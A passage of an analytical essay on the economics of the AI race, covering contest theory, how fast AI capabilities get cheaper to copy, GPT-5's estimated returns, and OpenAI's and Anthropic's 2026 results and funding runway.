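Some outsiders are becoming wary. Todd Schoenberger, an investment manager, told CNA in late November that the companies seem to be trying to "one-up each other" on spending while Wall Street doubts the spending is worthwhile. The cost of insuring the debt of Oracle, SpaceX and CoreWeave against default reached records that week. Lenders' opinions now matter more because four of the five biggest spenders spent more cash on capital investment in the third quarter than their operations generated, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez.

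### Where lasting losses come from

A company in any of these contests can choose to spend nothing, so one that judges its chances correctly won't enter expecting to lose money. Contest theory can therefore explain an industry that makes no profit on average, or that loses heavily in some years, but it can't by itself explain losses that continue year after year.

Over-optimism could keep the race going without profit. Suppose five equally good developers compete for a single prize of 200, and each believes it has a 40% chance of winning. Each spends 50 because it thinks its chance is worth 80. Its true chance is 20%, worth 40, and together the five spend 250 for a prize of 200. Losses should make developers less optimistic, but the most optimistic are also the last to leave, and new investors may be as optimistic as the old ones.

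Aims other than profit could have the same effect for longer. If a founder values leading the field at 100, on top of the 200 in money, he would pay up to 120 for a 40% chance of winning. That chance is worth only 80 to the other shareholders. Experience won't change his spending, because it isn't based on a mistake, and he can continue as long as he controls the company and it has the money.

The remaining possibility is that somebody else bears the loss. Suppose the true chance of winning is 20%, and a lender provides the full 50 in return for 60 if the developer wins. The shareholders put in nothing and have a 20% chance of keeping 140, which is worth 28. The lender has put in 50 for a claim worth 12. The shareholders are right to go ahead even though the project loses 10 on average, but they need a lender who misjudges the odds. Losses of this kind end once lenders demand a return that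 reflects the risk or refuse to lend.

Meta is the clearest candidate to keep funding AI at a loss after disappointing results, because Zuckerberg has a stated aim beyond profit and unusual control over a profitable company.

### Whether there is a single winner

In most of these examples, one company wins the whole prize, but recent releases make that outcome doubtful. Meta's Llama 4 scores 10 on the testing company Artificial Analysis's capabilities index. Muse Wonder Full, which Meta released about 18 months later, in October 2026, scores 56, two points behind the leader, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, according to CzechCrunch's *Zuckerberg ukázal AI, která má dostat Metu na vrchol*. Kantrowitz reports that Google's Gemini 4 Argon beats the latest public models from OpenAI and Anthropic on several tests. Pichai had already said in 2024 that the models were converging on similar basic capabilities.

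Catching up was expensive, however. Meta rebuilt its research team, and Wang says training Wonder took about ten times as much compute as training Muse Spark, which Meta released in April. Zuckerberg credited a large investment as well as scientific work, and said that Meta was "already working on the next step up", according to The Irish Times' *Mark Zuckerberg says Meta has reached AI ‘frontier’* (2026). Similar test scores don't prove that customers will switch. Meta also hasn't started a price war among business customers. Developers pay the same for Wonder as for Claude Opus 5.5, although Wang had suggested it would be much cheaper.

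If rivals catch up quickly, a lead is worth much less. Suppose the prize of 200 is four years of profits at 50 a year. If a competitor matches the model after six months, the prize falls to 25, and a 40% chance of winning it is worth 10. A company competing only for that lead would not pay 50 for the chance.

A company might still pay 50 to avoid falling behind. Say that it earns 80 from its existing customers, all of whom will leave if its next model is clearly worse than its rivals'. It should spend the 50 even if it never expects to lead. If every rival does the same, no one gains customers and each has 30 of its 80 left. Tullock's formula can also describe this market, with p₁ as the company's share of sales rather than its chance of winning everything. Each company then faces less risk but spends the same amount.

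How much a company will spend to keep up depends on how much profit it has to protect. Alphabet and Meta have large search and advertising businesses that they might lose to rivals with better AI. A developer with little profit to protect has less reason to continue, unless it expects to outlast its rivals and raise prices.

A single winner would be more plausible if each model helped its owner build the next one faster than rivals could follow. A small lead would then grow, and a company might rationally accept very large losses to gain that lead. Pichai gives this as one reason for staying at the frontier, but he also thinks the industry is "pretty far from the end state" of AI that improves itself, and says Google's systems still work alongside human researchers to improve AI.

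## The case that cheap chips and open models carry progress on

The arguments so far assume that AI progress comes from the companies that spend the most, but some people doubt this. Researchers have published many of the methods behind today's models, anyone can copy the weights (trained parameters) of an open model, and many organisations besides the leaders own or rent AI chips. Each capability also gets cheaper to reproduce every year. On this view, if the leading companies failed, universities, smaller companies and foreign developers would still have what they need to carry on.

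Some investors welcome this. The venture capital firm a16z credits open models from Meta, Mistral and others with lowering prices, because competing providers can host them cheaply. This competition spreads the technology but reduces profit margins, which can make it harder for developers to earn their money back. Epoch AI's *Algorithmic progress likely spurs more spending on compute, not less* reports that when the Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model with about a tenth of the compute of comparable models, many commentators predicted that developers would need fewer chips.

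Others find the prospect alarming. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) points out that export controls on chips may be much less effective than governments expect if better algorithms can bring large gains without more compute. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, worry that more people will be able to train models that help with cyberattacks or the design of biological weapons. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* considers an extreme case in which AI systems improve their own software so quickly that a shortage of hardware no longer holds them back. These writers are concerned with regulation and security rather than a funding crash, but the more easily capabilities spread, the less a crash at the leading companies would matter.

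### How fast a capability gets cheaper to copy

Catch-up progress is the fall over time in the cost of reproducing an existing capability. In an early example from Pilz and colleagues, training a program to classify images with 93% accuracy cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021, a fall of nearly fourfold a year. OpenAI's GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million to train in 2020, and two years later the company Mosaic claimed to match it for a tenth of the price. Both falls reflect cheaper hardware as well as better methods.

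Newer models are harder to compare because each test covers a narrow range of difficulty. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put 179 models and 38 tests on a single scale. They assumed that a model's score depends on the gap between its capability and the test's difficulty, and chose the values that best fitted 1,324 results. They then related a model's capability, C, to the number of calculations in its training, F:

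C = k log F + b

Here k is how much capability a developer gains from extra compute when the methods stay the same, and b is the quality of the methods. The estimate of k, 0.168, is an average across three families of Meta's Llama models, chosen because each family used one recipe at several sizes. Among the most capable models, b rose by 0.297 a year. To keep capability C constant, the natural log of compute F therefore has to fall by 0.297/0.168, or 1.77, each year. Since e^1.77 is about 6, the compute needed for a given capability falls about sixfold a year.

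This figure is very uncertain. The Llama 2 family alone implies a fourfold fall and Llama 3.1 a twentyfold one. The full range runs from no fall to a fiftyfold one. Following the models with the best methods, rather than the most capable ones, gives a central estimate of about ninefold.

Ho and colleagues left out models trained by distillation, which means training on the outputs of a stronger model, because the stronger model's compute doesn't appear in the copy's total. That makes sense for measuring the quality of methods, but distillation is a good shortcut for someone who only wants to reproduce a capability. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the dangers of advanced AI, includes distilled models in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025). Its Technical Governance Team took a series of scores on Artificial Analysis's index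 and, for each score, drew a line through the models that had reached it with less training compute than any model before them. The compute needed falls 16-fold a year on the median line and about 60-fold a year on a weighted average of the lines.

The median is more believable because a few steep lines pull up the average. At a score of 45, the line covers only seven months and falls at a rate of 30,000-fold a year. It begins with xAI's Grok 3, which used an enormous amount of compute. Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached the same level with far less about a week later, but methods did not improve that much in a week. At a score of 20, just below GPT-4's, the line covers more than two years and falls 8.6-fold a year.

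A commenter on *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress* argued that the whole result depended on Grok 3 and one Llama model. When the author removed both, the average fell to 44-fold a year but the median stayed at 16-fold, and the commenter withdrew the claim. Other objections remain. Developers may tune newer models to the tests, and models that reason at length need less training but cost more to run. The author's best guess is 20-fold a year, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between 2 and 200.

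If a developer spends $100 million on the final training run of a model with a new capability, the cost of matching it then falls as follows. The first row uses an older estimate, which covered 2012 to 2023 and only the initial phase of training.

| Fall each year | After one year | After two years | After three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | $33 million | $11 million | $3.7 million |
| 6-fold | $17 million | $2.8 million | $0.5 million |
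| 16-fold | $6.3 million | $390,000 | $24,000 |
| 60-fold | $1.7 million | $28,000 | $460 |

The bottom row is hard to believe as a forecast. GPT-4 reportedly cost up to $100 million in 2023, and training its equal today for $460 would be astonishing. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, whose author doubts the claims of very fast gains, gives a more modest example. A small project called nanochat matches GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, at 1/600th of the training cost. Over six or seven years, that means the cost fell by a factor of 2.5 to 3 a year, and this includes savings from cheaper hardware.

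Even the top rows understate what a follower would pay, because they count only the final run. Denain and Wu estimated that final runs took 12.3% of Z.ai's R&D compute spending. At that share, a follower's $3.7 million run would come with about $26 million of other research computing, although a developer that only copied should need fewer experiments.

Copying is also fast partly because the leaders have already done the hard part. A strong model can generate training data for weaker ones, and its release shows that the capability is possible. Better data may explain most of the measured gains, according to Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*. If the leaders stopped, followers could spend some years reproducing what the leaders had built, but after that they would have no stronger model to learn from. Fast catch-up is therefore weak evidence of how quickly followers could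 advance alone.

### Cheaper answers and more expensive records

Running a model of a given quality has also become much cheaper. Developers usually charge by the token, which is a word or part of a word. Epoch AI tracked the price of matching particular models' scores on six tests. GPT-4 cost $37.50 per million tokens at its release in March 2023 and scored 33% on a set of PhD-level science questions. By December 2024, Microsoft's small Phi 4 model scored 53% and cost 12 cents per million tokens. A line fitted to the prices in between falls 40-fold a year. For other tests and score levels, the rate ranges from 9-fold to 900-fold a year, but the fastest falls are recent and Epoch doubts that they will all persist.

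The price of a given class of model falls more slowly than the price of reaching a fixed score, probably in part because the models in each class keep improving. Du (2026) found in *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* that the price of economy models halves every 1.10 years and that of mid-range models every 1.55 years.

Token prices can also mislead, because newer models that reason at length use many more tokens. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) therefore calculated the cost of running a whole test by multiplying each model's token prices by the number of tokens it used, with prices from April 2024 to November 2025. Among models that offered the best score for their cost, the cost of a given score fell about fivefold a year on science questions and twelvefold on competition mathematics. The estimate for software engineering was also about fivefold, but it was based on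 too few models to rule out the possibility that costs hadn't fallen at all.

Some of this fall came from competition and cheaper hardware. To isolate the gain from better methods, the paper uses open-weight models, which any provider can host, so nobody can charge much more than the cost of computing. The cost of reaching a given score with these models fell about 4.6-fold a year. Hardware of a given performance gets about 30% cheaper each year, and dividing 4.6 by 1.43 to account for this leaves a roughly threefold yearly gain from better methods.

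A funding crash would affect these reasons for low prices differently. Axios' *Don't get used to cheap AI* reported in March 2026 that developers were keeping prices low to attract users, and would probably have to raise them once they had public shareholders to satisfy. Poor returns could end these discounts sooner. But the better methods would still be known, and hosts of open models would have no training costs to recover.

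Over the same period, Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running the best available model on these tests rose between 3-fold and 18-fold a year. Both trends can hold because the best model keeps changing. Suppose last year's best model used 1,000 tokens to answer a question, at $10 per million, so each answer cost 1 cent. This year a smaller model answers equally well for 0.2 cents, a fifth as much. The new best model can answer questions the old one could not. Its tokens cost half as much, at $5 per million, but it uses 20,000 of them per answer, so each answer costs 10 cents, ten times as much as one from last year's best model.

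This supports the diffusion argument more for existing capabilities than for new ones. Open models offered the best value at low and medium cost on the science questions, while closed models mostly held the highest scores. Among the best-value models, scores on those questions rose about half as fast when the researchers held the cost of running the test constant. The cost of generating answers may also make the next model harder to build, because developers now train models partly by having them attempt huge numbers of difficult tasks. A university with a few hundred chips could run last year's models but might not be able to afford that kind of training.

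### What the largest spender does with the same gains

Pilz and colleagues explain why wider access need not bring small developers any closer to the frontier. They describe a model's performance, p, as

p = fₐ(fₕ(i))

where i is the money spent on training compute, fₕ converts money into calculations, and fₐ converts calculations into performance. Better chips improve fₕ and better algorithms improve fₐ. A given performance then costs less, which they call the access effect. But a given budget also buys more performance, which they call the performance effect, and the richest developer enjoys it too.

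Suppose one developer can spend $1 billion on a training run and another $10 million, and the compute needed for a given result falls to a sixth of its previous level each year. The smaller developer can match the leader's current model in about 2.6 years. But by then the leader's $1 billion also buys 100 times as much effective compute, so the leader is still 100 times ahead. If it has also doubled its spending every year, it is nearly 600 times ahead.

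Poor returns could also narrow the gap by slowing the leader. If investors limited the leader to $100 million per training run, the smaller developer would be 1.3 years behind what the leader could then train, instead of 2.6. But the leader would need 1.3 years of better methods just to match its own last model, so the frontier would not advance during that time.

If the leader held its spending flat instead of cutting it, the frontier would keep moving. Ho and colleagues estimate that with training compute fixed, better methods alone would raise capability by about 0.3 units a year, a little over half the recent trend of 0.55. The estimate could be anywhere from 0.1 to 0.5, and it depends on researchers still finding improvements at the same rate. That may be optimistic, because Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* reports that the largest past advances took a lot of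 compute to develop, and *Linkpost on the Origins of Algorithmic Progress in AI* attributes most of the gains to methods that help more at larger scale.

The simple model assumes that everyone has the same methods, which favors small developers. OpenAI published details of GPT-2's design, data and algorithms in 2019, but almost nothing comparable for GPT-4 in 2023. DeepSeek published its methods and, as commentators said, this helped others train good models cheaply. But Epoch AI expects the main innovations in DeepSeek's V3 to work at the largest scales too, which gives the leaders a reason to train even bigger models.

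Small developers do catch up where extra performance stops being useful. Programs that read handwritten digits passed 99% accuracy in the early 2000s, so a larger budget now buys almost nothing. Many everyday uses of AI may reach a similar ceiling, and better methods would then reduce spending on compute. Epoch AI compares this with ordinary computing, whose share of the American economy rose to about 1% by 2000 and declined after the dot-com crash. It thinks new uses are more likely to keep appearing for AI, because AI could eventually replace much human labour. If so, most of the value will stay out of reach of small developers for longer.

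Released weights let people use a model without paying to train it. When Meta published Llama 2 in 2023, people who could never have trained it could run and modify it, and they could keep doing so even if Meta later went bankrupt. But somebody still has to pay to train each new model before anyone can copy it. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that open-weight models follow the frontier by a few months to a year, so closed developers were the first to reach most of the capabilities that open models spread.

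## How poor the returns are

Frontier developers lose money overall, but Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run OpenAI and Anthropic, suggest that their individual models don't. *Can AI companies become profitable?* (Sevilla, Petrovic and Ho of Epoch AI, 2026) summarizes their claim that each model earns enough to repay its own development cost, but that by then the company is spending even more on the next one.

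### Profitable models in a loss-making company

Suppose a developer spends $1 billion on its first model, and each later model costs three times as much as the one before. Each model earns twice its development cost in the year after release, once the developer has paid for inference. The accounts, in billions of dollars, look like this:

| Year | Earned from last year's model | Spent on next year's model | Result |
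|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| 2 | 2 | 3 | −1 |
| 3 | 6 | 9 | −3 |
| 4 | 18 | 27 | −9 |

Every model brings in twice what the developer spent on it, yet the developer's losses grow. If it spent $9 billion again in the fourth year instead of $27 billion, it would make a profit of $9 billion.

More generally, suppose a model costs R to develop and earns back mR, and the next model costs gR. The model makes a profit of (m − 1)R, while the company's result for the year is (m − g)R. Altman and Amodei are in effect claiming that m is more than 1 but less than g. If they are right, a developer whose investors leave can become profitable by growing its research budget more slowly. If m is below 1, the developer loses money even when the budget stays flat.

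### What GPT-5 earned

Sevilla and colleagues tested the claim on GPT-5, which OpenAI released on 7 August 2025 and replaced with GPT-5.2 on 11 December. OpenAI doesn't publish revenue for each model, so they counted all its sales in those four months, including access to older models. They published the study in January 2026 and revised it in March, after new information led them to raise their estimate of inference costs and remove the cost of computing for free users from the marketing budget.

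OpenAI's revenue first passed $1 billion a month in July 2025 and reached about $1.7 billion a month by the end of the year. If it grew steadily between those dates, revenue would have been about $1.5 billion a month over GPT-5's four months, or $6 billion in total.

For inference, they started from reports that OpenAI's gross margin for 2025 was 33%, which implies inference costs of $8.8 billion on revenue of $13.1 billion. They assigned GPT-5's four months a share of this cost in proportion to revenue and added a little for other equipment, which gave just over $4 billion. This left a gross profit of about $2 billion, a margin of roughly 30%. Because this margin is OpenAI's average for the year applied to four months, it can't show whether GPT-5 was cheaper or more expensive to run than earlier models.

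Staff who ran and sold the products cost about $1 billion, marketing $0.5 billion, and legal and office costs $0.2 billion. After these expenses, OpenAI roughly broke even before research spending. It also reportedly owed Microsoft about 20% of its revenue, or $1.2 billion. The study excludes this payment because it reflects one company's deal rather than the cost of providing AI.

Sevilla and colleagues then estimated the cost of developing GPT-5. They put OpenAI's total R&D spending in 2025 at $15 billion, including $8.3 billion for computing and $4.6 billion for staff. For GPT-5, they counted only what OpenAI spent between releasing its previous major model, o3, in April and releasing GPT-5 in August. Allowing for growth in spending over the year, they assigned 35% of the total, or about $5 billion, to this period.

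That share looks too high. The period covers 31% of the year and falls slightly before the middle, so if spending rose steadily, its share should be below 31%. At the study's growth rate of 2.3-fold a year, the share would be about 29%, or $4.3 billion. This correction doesn't change the conclusion, because even a 45% gross margin, the top of the study's 90% range of 25% to 45%, would have produced only $2.7 billion of gross profit. GPT-5 therefore earned back roughly 40% to 60% of the R&D spending counted against it.

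The choice of period matters more than the margin. The study leaves out earlier research that GPT-5 drew on, and it counts some spending that helped with later models. OpenAI also had little time to earn money from GPT-5, because Google's Gemini 3 Pro had arguably overtaken it within three months. At $0.5 billion of gross profit a month, earning back $5 billion would have taken ten months.

Sevilla and colleagues also tried counting GPT-5.2 as part of the same product. This raised the gross profit to about $4 billion by early March 2026, but it also raised development costs to more than $7 billion. They thought another three months of sales might close the gap.

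### The third quarter of 2026

Newer accounts show the two companies in very different positions. Anthropic had revenue of $16.96 billion and an operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026). Those figures come from the prospectus Anthropic filed with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the American market regulator, before listing its shares in November. OpenAI is still private, and its figures come from documents it showed investors, which Jin reported in *OpenAI Continues to Suffer Heavy Losses as Revenue Rises to $10 Billion*.

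ANI's *OpenAI continues to report heavy losses as revenue rises* shows that OpenAI's $10.9 billion loss is an adjusted figure. The closest match is therefore Anthropic's adjusted profit of about $2.5 billion, rather than the $567 million that headlines often use.

| Third quarter of 2026 | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $10 billion | $17 billion |
| Adjusted operating result | −$10.9 billion | +$2.5 billion |
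| Adjusted operating margin | −109% | 15% |
| Rise in adjusted costs since the second quarter, per extra dollar of revenue | about $1.25 | about $0.95 |

Anthropic's adjusted and actual results differ by $3.1 billion. About $2 billion of that is the charge for matching employees' charitable donations, and most of the rest is pay in shares. The donation charge used no cash and may not recur on that scale, so leaving it out gives a fairer picture of the business. Leaving out pay in shares is harder to justify, because without it Anthropic would have to offer its staff more cash. Anthropic made about $1.4 billion if share pay is counted as an expense and the donation charge is left out.

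OpenAI's true loss may also be larger than its adjusted loss. Sevilla and colleagues report that OpenAI awarded employees $6 billion in shares in 2025, an average of $1.5 billion a quarter. If OpenAI's adjusted figure leaves out share pay, as Anthropic's does, the gap between the companies stays wide with or without share pay.

The last row of the table comes from comparing the second and third quarters. OpenAI's revenue rose by $3.3 billion and its adjusted loss by $0.8 billion, so its costs must have risen by $4.1 billion. Its margin improved from −150% because it had been spending $2.50 per dollar of revenue, and each extra dollar of revenue added less than that to its costs. But the dollar loss will keep growing as long as each extra dollar of revenue adds more than a dollar of costs.

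Anthropic might have made a profit even with the donation charge if it had planned for more customers. It usually books computing capacity 12 to 18 months ahead, but demand exceeded what it had booked, so it bought $5 billion of short-term capacity at much higher prices, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic reports $567 million loss* (2026). If the full $5 billion fell in the third quarter, paying only 13% more than the long-term rate would account for the whole operating loss.

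The revenue figures aren't strictly comparable either. When a customer buys Claude through a cloud company such as Amazon, Anthropic counts the whole payment as revenue and the cloud company's cut as a cost. OpenAI counts only its own share of some of these sales, according to *OpenAI заработала рекордные $10 млрд за квартал* (2026). If a customer pays $100 and the cloud company keeps $16, Anthropic reports $100 in revenue, while OpenAI's method gives $84. Under both methods, the developer has $84 left for its other costs.

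The $16 in this example is realistic. Anthropic pays partners about 16% of what it earns through them, and such sales made up half of its revenue last year, according to Reuters' *OpenAI's Sep annualised revenue nears $50 billion, below earlier estimate* (2026). At the same proportions, OpenAI's method would reduce Anthropic's third-quarter revenue by about $1.4 billion, much less than its $7 billion lead. OpenAI's revenue might rise more under Anthropic's method if its partners keep a larger share.

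### How $70 billion became $50 billion

This difference in method contributed to a large error in the autumn. On 29 September, Hu and Singh reported in *OpenAI's annualized recurring revenue nears $70 billion, source says* that OpenAI's run rate had risen by more than 70% since the start of July. Shares in Oracle, which supplies OpenAI with computing power, rose 5.3%. Nine days later, a person familiar with the figures told Reuters that the September run rate was almost $50 billion, and that the $70 billion figure came mainly from an attempt to make OpenAI's revenue comparable with Anthropic's.

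Business Today's *OpenAI revenue correction exposes $20 billion estimate gap* (2026) gives a slightly different account. Investors heard that revenue had grown 70% and added that growth to an August figure of $40 billion that already included part of it, which gives $68 billion. Both accounts could be true if the $40 billion already followed Anthropic's method.

OpenAI's quarterly revenue supports the lower figure. If the run rate grew 70% during the quarter and ended at $50 billion, it began at about $29 billion. With steady growth between those levels, revenue for the quarter would total $9.7 billion, close to the $10 billion OpenAI reported. A run rate of $70 billion would mean revenue of $5.8 billion in September. That would leave $4.2 billion for July and August together, less than OpenAI earned in an average two months of the spring.

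OpenAI's run rate was still about $50 billion at the end of November, 20% below its internal target, which implies a target of about $62.5 billion. According to Business Standard, OpenAI replied that its run rate from business customers had doubled in the third quarter, but that figure doesn't cover October and November.

Even with the run rate stalled, fourth-quarter revenue would rise 25% to $12.5 billion, because most of the third quarter's growth came too late in that quarter to count in full. But if adjusted costs rose by another $4.1 billion, the adjusted loss would also be $12.5 billion.

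### Repaying a year of research

Comparing one year's research spending with the next year's earnings avoids having to decide which model each experiment was for. Anthropic passes this version of the test easily. Its running costs in 2025 were $12.65 billion, according to Reuters' *Anthropic's IPO filings* (2026). Epoch AI estimates that inference cost $2.7 billion that year, so R&D can't have cost much more than $10 billion. Based on Tom's Hardware's estimates of cost shares, Anthropic had about $10.8 billion of revenue left after inference, partner fees and marketing in the first half of 2026. Six months of sales therefore roughly covered the previous year's research, although some of the revenue came from models that Anthropic finished in 2026.

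The company's overall result supports the same conclusion. If a developer nearly breaks even while its research budget grows several-fold a year, it must be earning several times what it spent on research a year earlier, so m is close to g and well above 1.

OpenAI comes closer to recovering its research spending over a year than GPT-5 did over four months. Its 2026 revenue will be about $35 billion if it brings in $12.5 billion in the fourth quarter. It would need a gross margin of 43% on that revenue to recover the estimated $15 billion it spent on R&D in 2025. Its gross margin in 2025 was 33% by the figure Sevilla and colleagues used, or about 40% according to The Information, as quoted by a commenter on the newsletter Obsolete. At those margins, OpenAI would recover between 77% and 93% of its 2025 R&D spending, before paying for marketing or Microsoft's share.

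Altman and Amodei's claim therefore looks right for Anthropic in 2026 and somewhat too generous for OpenAI. OpenAI's leaked accounts for 2025 show an operating loss of $20.92 billion, according to Cape Fear Advisors. Without the estimated $15 billion of R&D, it would still have lost about $6 billion. This figure is rough because it subtracts an outside estimate from audited accounts, but it is large enough to suggest that, to become profitable, OpenAI would have had to raise prices or spend less on free users as well as stop research.

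Free users account for much of the difference between OpenAI's and Anthropic's gross margins. Sevilla and colleagues cite a report that OpenAI spent about $4.5 billion on inference for paying users in 2025, and they infer that free users cost it about another $4 billion. Leaving out free users would raise OpenAI's gross margin to about 66%. Anthropic excludes them from its gross margin, while OpenAI includes them, according to the report quoted on Obsolete.

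By November 2026, about 100 million people were paying for ChatGPT, or 8.5% of its weekly users, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (2026). OpenAI now shows advertisements in ChatGPT, but in August it expected them to bring in only about $1 billion a year, a quarter of what free users cost it in 2025.

### Whether the customers are getting their money's worth

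The companies' revenue will last only if customers gain more from AI than they pay for it. Anthropic's best evidence is its net revenue retention, which measures how much existing customers' spending has changed. It was about 900% in September, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026). For every $100 that customers had spent a year earlier, the same group, including those who had since left, was now spending about $900. Anthropic's revenue over the previous 12 months was about 13 times what it had been a year before. If the retention figure covers all customers and the same periods, about 70% of that revenue came from existing customers.

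People rarely increase their spending ninefold on something they find useless, but companies may still be experimenting, or may be paying for AI because their competitors do. A company might spend $10 million a year on programmers and another $1 million on Claude. Even if the programmers then produce 10% more, the subscription pays for itself only if the company can sell the extra software or employ fewer people.

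Forrester's *Anthropic’s Proposed IPO Will Change The Economics Of Enterprise AI* reports that some organizations have cut back on AI because usage charges rose quickly when nobody managed them. The executives in PYMNTS's survey, by contrast, planned no cuts to their AI budgets.

Anthropic's revenue could fall quickly if more customers cut back or left. In the first half of 2026, 83% of it came from usage rather than regular subscriptions, according to The Irish Times' *The story of AI giant Anthropic in three numbers* (2026). Five customers provided about a quarter of revenue in the first nine months, according to Muppidi and Hirsch's *7 figures to figure out Anthropic’s business*, and many customers can leave at any time.

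Some of the demand also depends on investors. Commenters on Obsolete point out that AI start-ups buy access to the leading models and resell it at a loss. A start-up might pay Anthropic $1.20 for every dollar it collects from its own users and cover the extra 20 cents with investors' money. Anthropic makes a profit on that sale, but in a funding crash the start-up would have to raise its prices or buy less. Anthropic's revenue could then fall even if the start-up's users still wanted its product.

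Other developers may be buying Claude's answers to train their own models. Anthropic has tried to limit this, but its amended filing doesn't show how much revenue these sales bring in, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Heads Into IPO With $567M Operating Loss, 1,127% Revenue Growth* (2026). If the amount is large, part of Anthropic's revenue comes from helping competitors catch up.

### Where optimists and sceptics part

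The blogger thezvi considers Anthropic profitable. He points to its operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter and its positive cash flow of $3.9 billion over the first half. Anthropic still had about $131 billion of the $141 billion it had raised. The cash flow is a little less impressive than it looks, because it includes more than $1 billion of interest on investors' money.

Anthropic has also beaten its own forecasts. In late 2025, it expected $15.2 billion in revenue for all of 2026, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic is betting on an audacious leap* (2025), but it brought in more than that in the first six months. OpenAI, meanwhile, expects larger losses than it once did. It planned to lose $47 billion in 2028, according to the same article, but by April 2026 it had raised that figure to $85 billion and expected no positive cash flow until after 2030, according to aicentral's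 *Race to a Trillion* (2026).

Sevilla and colleagues think AI companies could well become profitable, and they compare OpenAI with Uber, which accumulated a deficit of $32.5 billion over 14 years before its first profitable year in 2023. Uber's history shows that investors can be patient, but OpenAI is losing money much faster. Its adjusted losses in the second and third quarters of 2026 came to $21 billion, nearly two thirds of Uber's entire deficit.

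Sceptics question whether Anthropic's profits can last. Jay Goldberg, an analyst at Seaport Research Partners, expected the company to return to profit for one or two quarters and then lose money again, according to Hindustan Times. The research firm New Constructs valued Anthropic at $150 billion, according to Business Today, while the November share offering valued it at about $1.1 trillion, not counting options and similar claims (terms in The Tech Portal, *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since*, 2026). The gap reflects different expectations about growth, since it is too wide to come from different readings of last quarter's accounts.

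The newsletter Obsolete argues that because developers earn money on the average customer, they can eventually cover their research costs by growing. Critics reply that research is a recurring cost, because a model loses most of its value when a rival releases a better one, and the developer then has to replace it. Profitable customers do help to pay for research, but they pay for all of it only if revenue grows quickly enough or each model sells for long enough.

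Price cuts make it harder to increase revenue and margins. Anthropic said that one of its latest models completed tasks 40% more cheaply than the previous one. If customers pay 40% less per task, they have to buy 67% more tasks for revenue to stay the same. Anthropic says its growth sped up after an earlier price cut, and cheaper inference could protect its margin. But The Irish Times asks whether the latest cuts will expand the market or have started a ruinous price war.

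Anthropic's monthly growth fell from 88% in February to 4% in September, as calculated by the analyst Henry Blodget and reported by The Irish Times. Anthropic attributes part of the summer slowdown to the season, and thezvi expected its new Opus 5.5 model to revive growth. In October, investors cut their forecast for Anthropic's year-end run rate to about $74 billion, according to PYMNTS (2026). Sources had earlier told Reuters to expect $100 billion.

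Anthropic's compute bill is growing about fourfold a year, or roughly 12% a month. If revenue grows at the same rate, compute will keep costing just under 60 cents of each dollar of revenue. If revenue grows by only 4% a month, in a year it will be about $27 billion a quarter, while the compute bill will be $40 billion. Anthropic would then have to slow its spending, as far as its contracts allow, or find someone willing to pay the difference.

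## Who can go on paying for losses

If AI earns poor returns, somebody has to cover the shortfall out of other profits, savings or borrowed money. Here are the main payers in rough order of how long they could do so, with governments last because politics limits them more than money does:

| Payer | What it can draw on | What it owes or plans to spend | How long it could last |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft | Profits from advertising, shopping and software | More than $720 billion of capex in 2026 | Many years, if they build more slowly |
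| Anthropic | About $212 billion, plus its revenue | $895 billion of purchases and leases | Until 2028 in a bad case, longer if it can stop expanding |
| OpenAI | More than $130 billion, plus its revenue | About $750 billion of compute | Until early 2028 in a similar case |
| CoreWeave | $9 billion of expected advance payments, plus its revenue | $47 billion of debt | Months, if it keeps building without new money |
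| Governments | Taxes, borrowing and sovereign funds | Little so far | As long as politicians choose |

### Companies with other profits

According to Quiroz-Gutierrez, five companies may spend a total of $828 billion on capital investment this year: Amazon ($220 billion), Alphabet (up to $205 billion), Microsoft (about $170 billion), Meta (up to $145 billion) and SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI (up to $88 billion). Chang (2026) reports in *AI spending surge puts tech giants’ cash flow under scrutiny* that the first four are spending nearly three times as much as they did two years ago.

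Microsoft is the only one of the five whose operations still generate enough cash to cover its capex, but even its capex of $170 billion is 93% of the $183 billion in cash its operations generated in its last fiscal year. It is also a little under half of Microsoft's annual sales of roughly $364 billion, an estimate based on the September quarter, when $10 billion of revenue from OpenAI made up about 11% of sales.

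PYMNTS looked at a slightly different group of five, with Oracle in place of SpaceX, and found that in their latest quarter the companies spent a combined $31.8 billion more on property and equipment than their operations brought in. That is about $116 for every $100 of operating cash. If they could spend only their operating cash, they would have to cut their combined spending by at least 14%, and by more in practice, because Microsoft's surplus wouldn't be available to the other four. They would also have nothing left for dividends. But they could still spend nearly $200 billion a quarter for as long as their older businesses kept bringing in as much cash.

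Those businesses have begun to slow. InternetUA's *Техногіганти витратять $750 млрд на штучний інтелект попри уповільнення основного бізнесу* (2026) reports that Alphabet's advertising revenue grew at its slowest rate in five quarters. Amazon's advertising revenue grew 11%, its slowest growth since the company began publishing the figure in 2022. Sales in Amazon's own online shops rose only 2%, partly because it had moved a big annual sale to an earlier quarter.

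Cloud sales are growing much faster. Revenue from Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, rose 48% in a year to $33.2 billion. But if all of OpenAI's $10 billion went to Azure, one loss-making customer supplied 30% of that revenue. Microsoft's cloud business is therefore a less independent source of money than its office software.

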